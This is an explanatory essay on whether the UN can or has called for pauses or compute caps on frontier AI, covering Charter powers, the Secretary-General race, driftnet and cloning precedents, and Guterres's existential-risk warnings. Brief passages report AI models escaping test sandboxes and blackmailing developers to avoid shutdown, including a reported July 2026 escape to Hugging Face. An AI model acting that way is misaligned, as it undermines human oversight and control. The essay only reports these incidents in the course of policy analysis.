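# The United Nations and limits on frontier AI development

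## Who speaks for the UN on AI, and what their words bind

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states, founded in 1945 to keep the peace and help governments work together on common problems. Since 2023 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, has warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity, and he has favoured an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Over the same period, UN bodies have produced an expert report, several Security Council debates, a scientific panel and a yearly global dialogue. These do not add up to a single UN position. The Security Council can make decisions that legally bind member states, which the Secretary-General cannot do in a speech, so whether the UN has endorsed any limit on making more powerful AI depends partly on who spoke.

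*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse, unlike a model that only reads X-rays. The group changes constantly as more capable models are released, and a frontier model can be ordinary a year later.

*Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. For language models, engineers often estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Rule-makers like this figure because a developer can work it out before training starts, when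 there is no model to test yet. But it is only a rough measure of ability, because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of calculations.

A *pause* is a temporary stop to the development of more capable models, and a pause set by a public authority is a moratorium. Models already in service keep running, and somebody has to decide when, or on what condition, development may resume. A *compute cap* is a ceiling on the training compute that any developer may use for one model, and it needs no end date. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would rule out the imaginary model above, but the same company could still train ten models with a tenth of the compute each.

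Governments have a new reason to discuss such measures. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower AI development, while the heads of the chip designer Nvidia and of Meta wanted to keep moving fast. The Romanian news channel Digi24, in *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*, reported this split alongside the response in Washington, where President Donald Trump convened industry leaders and they adopted a voluntary code of conduct. The case for taking the matter to the UN is roughly that a company or country that slows down alone risks losing its lead to a rival, and the United States and China are competing for supremacy in AI.

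Guterres raised AI in the Security Council again on 24 November 2026, during a debate on conflict and technological change. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework for managing those risks under independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Baselines and evaluations are not a pause or a cap, though they could accompany one. Speaking in the Council's chamber also did not make his statement the Council's position.

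### The powers of each part

Suppose someone at the UN said, "States should halt training above a threshold." This statement combines a pause with a compute cap, without saying what the threshold is, how long the halt would last or how compliance would be checked. Any obligation it created would depend on the speaker's powers under the United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation and that every member has accepted.

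Most of *Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter deals with the Secretary-General's job. Article 97 makes him the organisation's "chief administrative officer". Article 98 has him attend meetings of the main UN organs (decision-making bodies that the Charter sets up), carry out the tasks they give him, and report to the General Assembly every year. His one independent political power, under Article 99, is to bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security. None of these articles lets him make rules for states or companies.

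So if Guterres said the invented sentence, no state would have to do anything. He could bring the danger to the Council, propose a treaty, or invite governments and companies to talk. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* quotes Michelle Bachelet, a former UN human rights chief who was then running to succeed Guterres, as saying that the Secretary-General "has to be a convener". But Article 100 forbids him to take instructions from any government, so he can raise a risk that governments with AI companies of their own would rather leave alone. That independence also makes his words poor evidence of what any government would accept.

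The General Assembly is where all 193 member governments themselves take a position, with one vote each. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss nearly anything and make recommendations to the members, to the Security Council or to both. A recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, which is 129 if everybody votes. The Assembly must refer any question of peace and security that calls for action to the Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks.

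If the Assembly adopted the invented sentence, it would be advice backed by a majority of the world's governments. The states where developers train frontier models could vote against it and let the training continue without breaking any duty under the Charter. It would still matter more than the same sentence from the Secretary-General, because it would show what governments are willing to endorse. Under Article 13 the Assembly also starts studies and encourages the development of international law, so a call for a halt might lead to negotiations on a treaty, which would bind the states that joined it. The main area in which the Assembly does more than recommend is money. It approves the UN's budget and apportions the costs among the members, and a state that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote. The Assembly could therefore fund an office to study training thresholds far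 more easily than it could impose a threshold.

The Security Council can go further, because under Article 25 of the Charter all UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". It has fifteen members, five of them permanent (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and ten elected for two years. To use its enforcement powers under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations in whole or in part (Article 41), and if those are inadequate it may use armed force (Article 42). An embargo on AI chips would fit Article 41 quite well.

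The United Nations' *Repertory of Practice of United Nations Organs* lists four resolutions between 1985 and 1999 in which the Security Council expressly invoked Article 25 of the UN Charter, three of them to stress Iraq's obligation to comply. The Council has also set binding rules on weapons for every state at once.

Yet if the Council adopted the invented sentence word for word, it would probably bind nobody. Article 39 allows the Council either to recommend or to decide, and "should" is the language of recommendation. For a binding halt, the members would have to determine that frontier training, or some state's conduct of it, threatened the peace, and then *decide* that states *shall* stop it. They would also have to specify the threshold, because states cannot comply with an undefined one. Even then, the duty would fall on states, and a company in California or Hangzhou would be bound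 only once its own government put that duty into domestic law or an order.

Chapter VII also matters because its enforcement measures are the stated exception to Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". A company training a model in a data centre at home looks a lot like such a matter. A government resisting a halt would presumably argue that its companies' training runs do not threaten the peace, so the dispute would be over the Security Council's determination under Article 39.

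The voting rules are the larger obstacle. As The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Security Council* explains, a Council decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members opposes it. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council decisions on it under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, but not under Chapter VII. The United States or China could therefore veto a halt aimed at its own companies, or one that it expected would do it more harm than its rival. The Council could legally impose a binding limit on AI development, but only if the two governments with the most to lose from it agreed.

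Experts who advise the UN have none of these powers. The Assembly and the Council can set up subsidiary bodies, and the Secretary-General can appoint advisers. Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI reported in September 2024, and the Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. If a group like that wrote the invented sentence, it would be a professional judgement, as good as the reasons given for it. Governments could quote it in a negotiation or ignore it. Publishing it under the UN logo would not make it the General Assembly's position, although news headlines might well present it that way.

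Specialised agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union, have their own founding treaties, member states and governing bodies, and work with the UN by agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material, is a related organisation with its own statute. These bodies are more independent of UN headquarters than their place in the UN system suggests. Even on the specialised agencies' administrative budgets, the General Assembly can only examine them and make recommendations. An agency that issued the invented sentence would bind its members only as far as they had agreed to be bound, in its founding treaty or a later agreement. No existing agency has a mandate to license or stop the training of AI models. States would have to grant one, and those that declined would not be bound by the rule.

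### The next Secretary-General

Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December he had no successor. Digi24 reports that he wants states to develop the risk framework by 2027, so someone else will have to see it through. It also reports that he will advise his successor to make sure AI is properly regulated so that humanity keeps control of its world, but the successor will be free to ignore this advice.

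The Security Council recommends a candidate for Secretary-General, which requires at least nine votes and no veto. The General Assembly then appoints the candidate by simple majority, according to The Straits Times' *UN chief candidates make case for restoring world body's stature*. States nominate the candidates, who submit a vision statement, a curriculum vitae and a disclosure of campaign finances, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The Council tests their support in straw polls, informal secret ballots in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". Aydogan (2026) reported the first straw poll on 30 July. In the tenth, on 30 November, the permanent members used red ballots so that a likely veto would show without revealing whose it was.

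The Council does not publish the results, and Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) describes its figures as leaked. The fuller count below comes from *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, an Associated Press story carried by Business Standard.

| Candidate | Present or former post | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among the "discourage" votes |
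|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | Head of UN Trade and Development | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | Former UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | Head of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Only Grynspan has the required nine votes, and two permanent members oppose her. Nusseibeh's position has improved fastest; ten days earlier, three permanent members had marked her "discourage". A "discourage" mark in a straw poll is not yet a veto, and governments sometimes change their minds, including in return for concessions. Four more candidates trail well behind, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*: Olara Otunnu of Uganda, Feridun Sinirlioğlu of Türkiye, and María Fernanda Espinosa and Ivonne A-Baki, both of Ecuador. Bachelet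 has withdrawn.

The Charter has no provision for a Council that cannot agree on a Secretary-General (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has spoken of "contingency plans", and some diplomats expect one of the under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker. The Business Standard story describes two precedents. In 1950, when the Soviet Union refused to give Trygve Lie a second term, the Assembly voted on its own to extend his time in office by three years. After Dag Hammarskjöld died in 1961, it appointed U Thant acting Secretary-General for the rest of the term. A caretaker could still warn the Council about AI, but would probably struggle to get governments to negotiate a framework that several of them do not want.

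The candidates have said little on record about AI itself. Six of them, including Bachelet, took questions at a town hall in the Assembly chamber on 23 July, before Nusseibeh had entered the race. Legit.ng quotes Grossi as doubtful about an "IAEA for AI", because "the diffuse way in which models are developed makes that difficult". He preferred a collaborative platform for defining rules of behaviour, without stifling innovation and with a human always in the loop. Grossi runs the IAEA, so his doubt deserves some weight, but his point about diffuse development fits AI in general better than it fits frontier models, which few companies can afford to train. Grynspan wanted AI to spread faster so that digital divides do not widen. Rodrigues Birkett spoke of young people's worries about jobs and creativity. In these remarks, none of the three called for a pause or a compute cap.

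A-Baki went furthest, telling AFP in September that states should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, in an interview carried by Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Taken literally, that could mean limits on who may build the technology at all, but in the published remarks she proposed no threshold, inspectors or draft treaty. She did set a condition, that the United States and China, which can each veto her candidacy, must reach an agreement on the technology's future.

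## Limits on development and limits on use

A-Baki's comparison with nuclear weapons could mean a ban, licensing or inspections. UN statements on AI are often this vague, and listeners can interpret the same speech as a call to stop building frontier models or to build them more carefully.

A *limit on development* is a rule that stops, slows or caps the development of more capable AI models, whatever people use them for. A *limit on use* forbids or restricts particular applications of AI, but not the development of models. A city's ban on police use of face recognition is a limit on use. A compute cap is a limit on development, and it would apply equally to a model for designing medicines and one for designing weapons.

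Much of what UN officials ask for is neither. The table sorts the possible requests into six steps, each with an invented example.

| Step | What the speaker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | Attention to a danger | "AI could escape human control." |
| 2. Safety standards | Common rules or tests for building and releasing models | "Developers should test every model for cyber risks and publish the results." |
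| 3. Limit on use | An end to some application | "No government should score its citizens with AI." |
| 4. Institution that can verify | An outside body with the power to check | "International inspectors should have access to data centres." |
| 5. Measure at a capability threshold | A fixed response once AI reaches a defined level of ability | "If a model can copy itself to other computers, its developer must keep it offline." |
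| 6. Halt or cap on development | A stop, a pause or a ceiling | "Nobody should train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP." |

The steps are ordered roughly from least to most burdensome for a frontier developer, but a speaker can skip some of them. A treaty could cap training without providing for inspectors, and an agency like the IAEA could work solely on checking safety standards. A speech may also mention several steps, and the fair reading is the highest one its wording supports. Thresholds need the closest reading, because crossing one could trigger anything from better server-room security to a complete halt.

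Statements also differ in who made them and in whether they are exploratory, recommended or binding. The source matters because a Secretary-General, an expert panel and the Security Council have very different powers. An exploratory statement raises an option without calling for it, a recommendation calls for it, and a binding rule makes it a legal duty. An adviser's statement that a pause "merits study" and a treaty that imposes a pause both reach the last step, but they differ in source and legal force.

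### What a UN call for a halt looks like

The UN General Assembly has previously called for a halt to fishing with large driftnets, which hang in the open sea and catch almost anything that swims into them. The nets could be 48 kilometres long or more, according to the Assembly's *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989). The Assembly followed this with resolution 46/215, the *Resolution on Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1991), which it adopted without a vote on 20 December 1991.

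In that text the UN General Assembly (1991) made clear what was supposed to stop, where, and by when. It called on all members of the international community to halve their driftnet fishing on the high seas by 30 June 1992, using fewer vessels, shorter nets and smaller fishing areas. A global moratorium was to be in full effect by 31 December 1992. The Assembly also invited reports of violations and asked the Secretary-General to report on progress a year later.

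The Assembly put the burden of proof on the fishing fleets. It noted that some states had reviewed the best available data and "failed to conclude" that the nets did no harm to conservation, and that nobody had shown how to prevent the harm fully. It accepted that fishing communities would lose income. By the same reasoning, the Assembly could adopt a resolution on frontier AI if it found that developers had failed to show the next model was safe, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

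The resolution was not binding, but it seems to have worked fairly well. In December 1994 an Assembly committee adopted by consensus a new text that welcomed "substantial progress" since 1992, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing and Its Impact on the Living Marine Resources*. The moratorium was not the only cause, since driftnet fleets had left the South Pacific before the Assembly acted. It also had the support of a powerful government. Salem Press' *Great Events from History* describes heavy lobbying for it by the administration of President George H. W. Bush, after campaigns by Greenpeace and other groups. The moratorium applied only on the high seas, which belong to no state, whereas AI companies train their models in data centres on some state's territory.

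Human cloning is a closer parallel because the dispute was about research. Reproductive cloning would implant a cloned embryo to produce a baby, while therapeutic cloning makes cloned embryos for stem cells and medical research and never implants them. When UN members began discussing a treaty in 2001, nearly all of them wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about whether to ban therapeutic cloning too. In effect, one camp wanted to limit how laboratories used cloned embryos, and the other wanted to limit development by banning anyone from making them.

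UN members never agreed on a treaty against human reproductive cloning. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the debate for two years (United Nations, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*). The members then settled for a declaration, which the committee approved by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005).

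The full General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning in March 2005, as resolution 59/280, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The United Nations press release lists another 36 members as absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. The declaration asked states to ban human cloning of every kind "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. This can mean either that all human cloning is incompatible with human dignity or that states should ban only the forms that are. South Africa's delegate said the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that states could continue their research.

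Britain, which had voted against the UN declaration on human cloning, called it a weak political statement that would not affect British support for stem cell research. India, South Korea, the Netherlands and Thailand pointed out that it was not binding, and China promised to keep strict controls on therapeutic cloning rather than ban it. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban* reported that George W. Bush's administration claimed a victory. But the declaration set no dates and provided for no follow-up, and it changed little in countries that allowed the research.

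Both resolutions were General Assembly recommendations, and both reach the last step of the yardstick for their own subjects. If the Assembly called for a halt to frontier training over the objections of the United States and China, the cloning vote would be the better guide to what happened next.

### The human rights office

UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) reported that Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called in September 2021 for moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems until adequate safeguards were in place. The High Commissioner reports to the Human Rights Council, which cannot bind governments. A reader in 2026 would probably take the headline of DW's *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021) to mean a pause in training.

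The United Nations report behind her call concerns AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, above all remote biometric recognition, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Authorities would have to stop using it in public spaces until they could show that it met privacy standards and had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. She also wanted outright bans on social scoring by governments (rating citizens by their behaviour) and on systems that sort people on grounds such as race. None of these rules would limit the size of the models a company could train.

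A few phrases in the report go beyond limits on use. Bachelet wrote of prohibiting "certain AI technologies", as well as applications, and wanted independent oversight of development. But in her final recommendations to states, the bans cover "applications" and the moratoriums cover "sale and use". A moratorium on sales can discourage development, since few companies will build a product they can't sell. That works on a firm that makes only face recognition software, but hardly at all on a developer whose general-purpose model has thousands of other uses.

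Member states were less enthusiastic than the High Commissioner. In resolution 48/4, from the same session, the UN Human Rights Council noted her office's reports "with interest". APC, a network of civil society groups, said the Council now had to go further and champion a global moratorium on private surveillance technology, which suggests the Council had not done so. Bachelet's call for a limit on use is therefore a recommendation from the head of one UN office.

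Her successor, Volker Türk, has come closer to addressing development. In a speech transcribed by the United Nations, he pointed out that a new drug goes through 10 to 15 years of trials and review before it reaches the market, and asked whether the world was taking the same care with AI. In India in February 2026, he told UN News (2026) that companies need to assess AI's effects on human rights during design and development as well as deployment. His office's June 2026 report sets out states' duties throughout an AI system's life, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. These safety standards apply before a model exists, but they do not limit what a developer that meets them may build.

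Türk was much blunter at the opening of a Human Rights Council session on 7 September 2026. In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) said he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, "too powerful". He wanted "cast iron guarantees" of safety, and he urged the countries that host AI companies or supply them to agree on red lines, with independent verification. According to Gulf Daily News, his office said the risks included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, which are broader and milder dangers than extinction.

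Türk's speech contains a warning, a demand for safety standards and a call for verification, but only part of a capability threshold. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) gives him slightly too much credit for proposing a new kind of limit. It contrasts the European Union's AI Act, whose bans on social scoring and several other practices all concern how people apply AI, with Türk's limit on what a system may be capable of. But escape and blackmail are things a system does, and a weaker model might do them while a stronger one did not. A capability threshold also needs a response as well as a level, and Türk didn't say what should happen to an AI that is too powerful.

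A week later Türk wrote to governments and AI developers. Arab News' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* quotes his view that the "race towards ever more powerful AI" raises existential risks. To Thema Online's *Τα Ηνωμένα Έθνη καλούν σε «επείγουσα δράση» απέναντι σε «πρωτοφανείς κινδύνους»* adds that he considered self-regulation an urgent first step but not enough. He wanted the few countries that host AI developers to hold them to responsible conduct and to align their rules so that competition would not weaken those rules. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. In the published passages, Türk asked states and companies to "chart a path for action" rather than endorsing that proposal. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*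 reports a more explicit request, for a moratorium on frontier AI.

His influence on the governments that matter most is also doubtful. Gulf Daily News reports that he won his second term in July despite opposition from both the United States and Russia.

### What governments have agreed to

UNESCO, the UN's specialised agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation sets a limit on use, stating that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Two months earlier, Bachelet's report had cited a draft of it to support her proposed ban on social scoring. The Recommendation carries more political weight than her report because governments adopted it, but it does not bind them.

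The General Assembly addressed the subject in March 2024 in resolution 78/265, which the United States drafted and members adopted without a vote. The Assembly called on states, and on others where applicable, to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The compliance wording is close to Bachelet's, but the resolution does not include the moratorium she called for. It does not cover military AI.

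This is the broadest agreement UN members have reached on not using some kinds of AI, but it is much vaguer than the driftnet resolution. The Assembly named no system that states should stop using, set no date, and left each government to decide which risks are undue. Governments could support it without having to switch anything off, which probably helps explain why none objected.

The one limit Guterres wants to make binding is a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. In September 2025 he again called for this ban, with a legally binding instrument by 2026, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Such a treaty might well forbid states to build the weapons as well as use them. For AI, it would still be a limit on use, because developers could keep making more capable models as long as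 nobody used them to kill people without human control.

Government experts have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They work by consensus, so a single state can block a result. On 24 November 2026, Guterres was still urging governments to launch negotiations on a treaty, Xinhua reported, so he will almost certainly miss his end-of-year deadline. The weapons appear to be in use already. In September, Türk told the Human Rights Council of reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and that Ukraine had field-tested such weapons too.

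Governments have not started to negotiate even a fairly narrow ban that the Secretary-General has urged for years. A halt to frontier training would require more of the same powers, and they would lose something they value at least as much.

### Where the line gives way

For most of the AI that worried Bachelet, governments can restrict use without restricting development. A police force that scans faces in a square is easy to identify, and a court can order it to stop without requiring anyone to delete a model or cancel a training run. Banning development to prevent this would be unreasonable, since the same image recognition software also sorts holiday photos.

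The distinction between limiting development and limiting use is harder to defend when a single hidden use could be a disaster. Suppose that twenty people a year try to get a model's help in making a dangerous virus, and that a well-policed ban on this use stops 95% of them. One person a year still gets through, and that may be enough to cause a disaster. A ban on social scoring that governments obeyed 95% of the time would be a success, because the harm from social scoring shrinks with the number of offenders. The virus problem is worse if the developer has published the model's weights (the file of numbers that a model learns in training), since anyone can then run a private copy and remove its safeguards.

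Some dangers also arise before a model is used in the ordinary sense. According to The Next Web, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models broke out of its isolated test environment in July 2026 and reached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rules about what customers may do with a model would not have helped, because the developer was still testing it. Regulators could count testing as a use, but they would then be regulating a stage of development.

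Safety standards could still offer protection without a ban on building the model. Examples are better isolation during tests and a rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models. A limit on use requires a limit on development only if developers can't contain a model while they make it, or if nobody can police it afterwards. The July escape is evidence that containment fails at least sometimes, even at a leading company, but it doesn't show that containment must fail. People who disagree about a halt often disagree about whether it must.

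A safety standard can also halt development if nobody can meet it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, told the Security Council in September 2025 that scientists still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people. If he is right, and states required Türk's "cast iron guarantees" before the next model could be trained, training would stop. A rule based on Türk's comparison with medicines would have a similar effect. Drug approval is formally a limit on sale, since a company may make a new molecule in its laboratory without 10 years of trials. But frontier models become outdated quickly, and few investors would pay for one that had to wait 10 years. Türk proposed neither rule. He demanded guarantees without making training depend on them, and he raised the waiting time for medicines as a question.

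Resolution 78/265 should be read as a limit on use, though an advocate of a halt could make the same argument about it. If every use of some future model poses undue risks to human rights, the argument would go, then states have already agreed not to use it, and there is no point in making it. But the Assembly's members never discussed that conclusion. They agreed about use and did not define "undue", and the United States, which drafted the resolution, is unlikely to have wanted to ban its own industry's next product. A UN statement should therefore count as a limit on development only if the speaker says so, or sets a condition that developers could meet only by not training the model.

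A limit on development also doesn't replace a limit on use. Under a worldwide compute cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, police could still scan every face in a public square and a government could still score its citizens, because the models for those tasks need only a tiny fraction of that compute.

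## Existential risk in the Secretary-General's warnings

People who want to limit AI development itself, as well as its harmful uses, usually argue that advanced AI is an existential risk. Researchers in the field use that term for risks that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Politicians use "existential" more loosely, for anything that threatens a country, an industry or a way of life. Guterres has applied the word to AI since at least June 2023, and it isn't always clear which meaning he intends.

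### The press briefing of June 2023

On 12 June 2023, Guterres met reporters in New York to launch a policy brief on hate speech and disinformation online. Two weeks earlier, hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Guterres said in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* that these experts had declared AI an "existential threat to humanity", on a par with nuclear war, and that the world must take their warnings seriously.

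Guterres's summary was slightly stronger than the statement the signatories had endorsed. They wanted the risk of extinction from AI to get the kind of priority that nuclear war gets, but they did not claim that the two risks were equally large. Massoud (2023), writing for The National, went further, opening with Guterres himself warning that AI was a threat on a par with nuclear war. The article quoted his attribution to the scientists only further down, so the claim that the risks were equal seemed to come from him.

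When an Al Jazeera reporter asked Guterres for his own assessment, he said that the opportunities were immense but that AI might remove human agency, which he called "the central question". He said everything possible had to be done to keep AI's evolution from creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control". He did not say how likely this loss of control was or explain how it might happen.

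Earlier in the briefing, Guterres had used the phrase "human agency" about something much smaller, when he described autonomous weapons as able to kill "without human agency". A drone that picks its own target takes one decision away from people, while the monster he warned of would take away all of them. Governments could address the drone by limiting its use, but such limits would do little about the monster.

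### From the developers' warning to his own

The table follows the word "existential" through his main speeches on AI up to July 2026.

| Occasion | Who calls the threat existential | Main dangers Guterres named |
|---|---|---|
| Press briefing, 12 June 2023 | Scientists and developers | Loss of human agency, autonomous weapons, online hate and disinformation |
| Security Council, 18 July 2023 | AI's creators | Attacks by terrorists, criminals or states; AI combined with nuclear weapons or biotechnology; malfunctions; disinformation |
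| General Assembly, 19 September 2023 | Guterres, about "disruptive technologies" | Danger beyond human control, disinformation, surveillance, autonomous weapons |
| Davos, 17 January 2024 | Guterres | Unintended consequences, inequality, companies' disregard for human rights |
| General Assembly, 24 September 2024 | Guterres | Concentrated power, manipulation, a world split into rival blocs |
| Davos, January 2025 | Guterres | Deception, disrupted labour markets, use on the battlefield, inequality |
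| Launch of the Scientific Panel's report, 1 July 2026 | Nobody (he did not use the word) | Governments and people losing their say |

In July 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023) still credited AI's creators with the warning that "potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead". Guterres himself warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on an unimaginable scale. He called the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons or biotechnology "deeply alarming" and urged states always to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Most of these scenarios involve people causing a catastrophe on purpose, which would not require AI to escape human control.

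Two months later, he gave the warning without attributing it to others. In the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2023), he counted disruptive technologies among "a host of existential threats" and said that generative AI, which produces text and images, may lead humanity "across a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control". In the United Nations' *Special Address to the World Economic Forum* (2024), given at the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, he spoke of "serious, even existential threats" from the climate and from the runaway development of AI without guardrails.

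But as he came to make the claim himself, the danger he described looked less like extinction. In September 2024 he told the General Assembly that the world faced two existential threats, climate change and the rapid advance of technology, particularly AI. The harms he went on to describe in the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2024) are political. He said a handful of companies and individuals had amassed enormous power over AI, with little oversight. He feared that without a global approach there would be a "Great Fracture", with two internets, two markets and two economies, and every country forced to pick a side. People would survive such a fracture and could in principle undo it.

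The Davos speech of January 2025 follows the same pattern. In *Secretary-General's Special Address at the World Economic Forum*, Guterres said that nuclear weapons were "no longer alone" as an existential threat, because the climate crisis and the ungoverned expansion of AI also threatened "to upend life as we know it". He then listed AI's harms as deception, disrupted economies, lost trust, chilling effects on the battlefield and deeper inequality. He again spoke of a monster, but he meant the world's addiction to fossil fuels.

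The Secretary-General never retracted his 2023 remarks, and he may have left the worst scenarios out of later speeches because the passages on AI were short. Still, the 2023 briefing, where he warned of losing control of AI, is stronger evidence that he believes AI could wipe out humanity than his later uses of "existential".

The same goes for "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", one of his best-known lines, which he delivered to the Security Council on 24 September 2025. In the next sentence, which Ada Derana's *UN chief stresses need to ensure human control of AI* (2025) also quotes, he said that humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions. He went on to ask for human control in every use of force, so the line may be less about extinction than it sounds. *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025) summarises his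 message as vast potential but grave risks if governments leave AI unregulated.

By the launch of the Scientific Panel's first report on 1 July 2026, Guterres was using milder words than the Panel's co-chairs. One of them, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that control of the most advanced systems "is not guaranteed", as The National reported. The other, Yoshua Bengio, said that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks might lead to catastrophic outcomes, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Guterres spoke before them and left the findings to them, out of respect for the Panel's independence. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he concluded that governments and people would lose their say in the outcome if AI kept advancing without shared rules. He had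 worried about human agency before, and now applied that concern to voters and ministers. At another press conference, before the Panel had reported, he was asked about the use of AI in Gaza and named the weaponisation of AI as a major concern (United Nations).

### The argument for a limit, and where he leaves it

An argument from existential risk to a limit on development could run as follows.

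1. AI may cause an irreversible catastrophe.
2. Safeguards are falling behind AI's capabilities.
3. Governments must protect people from such a catastrophe.
4. Therefore, governments should limit the development of more capable AI, at least until the safeguards catch up.

Guterres accepts something close to the first premise. Crossing the Rubicon, the river Julius Caesar crossed to start a civil war, is a standard image for an irreversible step. He said only that AI *may* lead to such a step, but a possibility is enough for this kind of argument. If a technology had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, which would justify a very expensive precaution. The weak point is the 1% figure, which is invented for this example. Guterres has never offered a figure of his own.

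Guterres has affirmed the second premise more firmly than any other. In December 2024 he told the Security Council that AI was outpacing humanity's ability to govern it, and that "every moment of delay" in setting up international guardrails increased the risk for everyone (UN Geneva, 2024). His remark at Davos that January that "every new iteration of generative AI increases the risk of serious unintended consequences" is even more useful to advocates of a pause. A new iteration is a step in development, however it is later used. If each one adds risk, making fewer of them, or making them more slowly, should reduce the risk, though Guterres didn't say so.

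The case for slowing AI development depends heavily on which safeguards are lagging. Guterres mostly talks about laws and institutions, and governments could close that gap by working faster. Bengio's concern is partly technical. He told reporters in July 2026 that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI will follow instructions or laws, and governments can't legislate a method that scientists haven't found. Quick and competent regulation might be enough if only laws and institutions are lagging, but if Bengio is also right, the case for slowing development while scientists work is much stronger.

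Guterres readily accepts the third premise. He told the Security Council in July 2023 that without action on these risks "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations". He also took the UN Charter's reference to protecting succeeding generations as a mandate to bring everyone together against long-term global risks, and he counted AI among them.

These warnings justify limiting AI development only if limits would protect people better than the alternatives, and if that protection would outweigh the drawbacks. Guterres doesn't say this in any of these speeches. At Davos he called the threat "runaway development" in 2024 and "ungoverned" AI in 2025, and the natural remedy for either is to govern AI. He asked governments and companies to work together on risk management frameworks, and to monitor and reduce future harms. In November 2026 he was still asking for common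 baselines and independent oversight.

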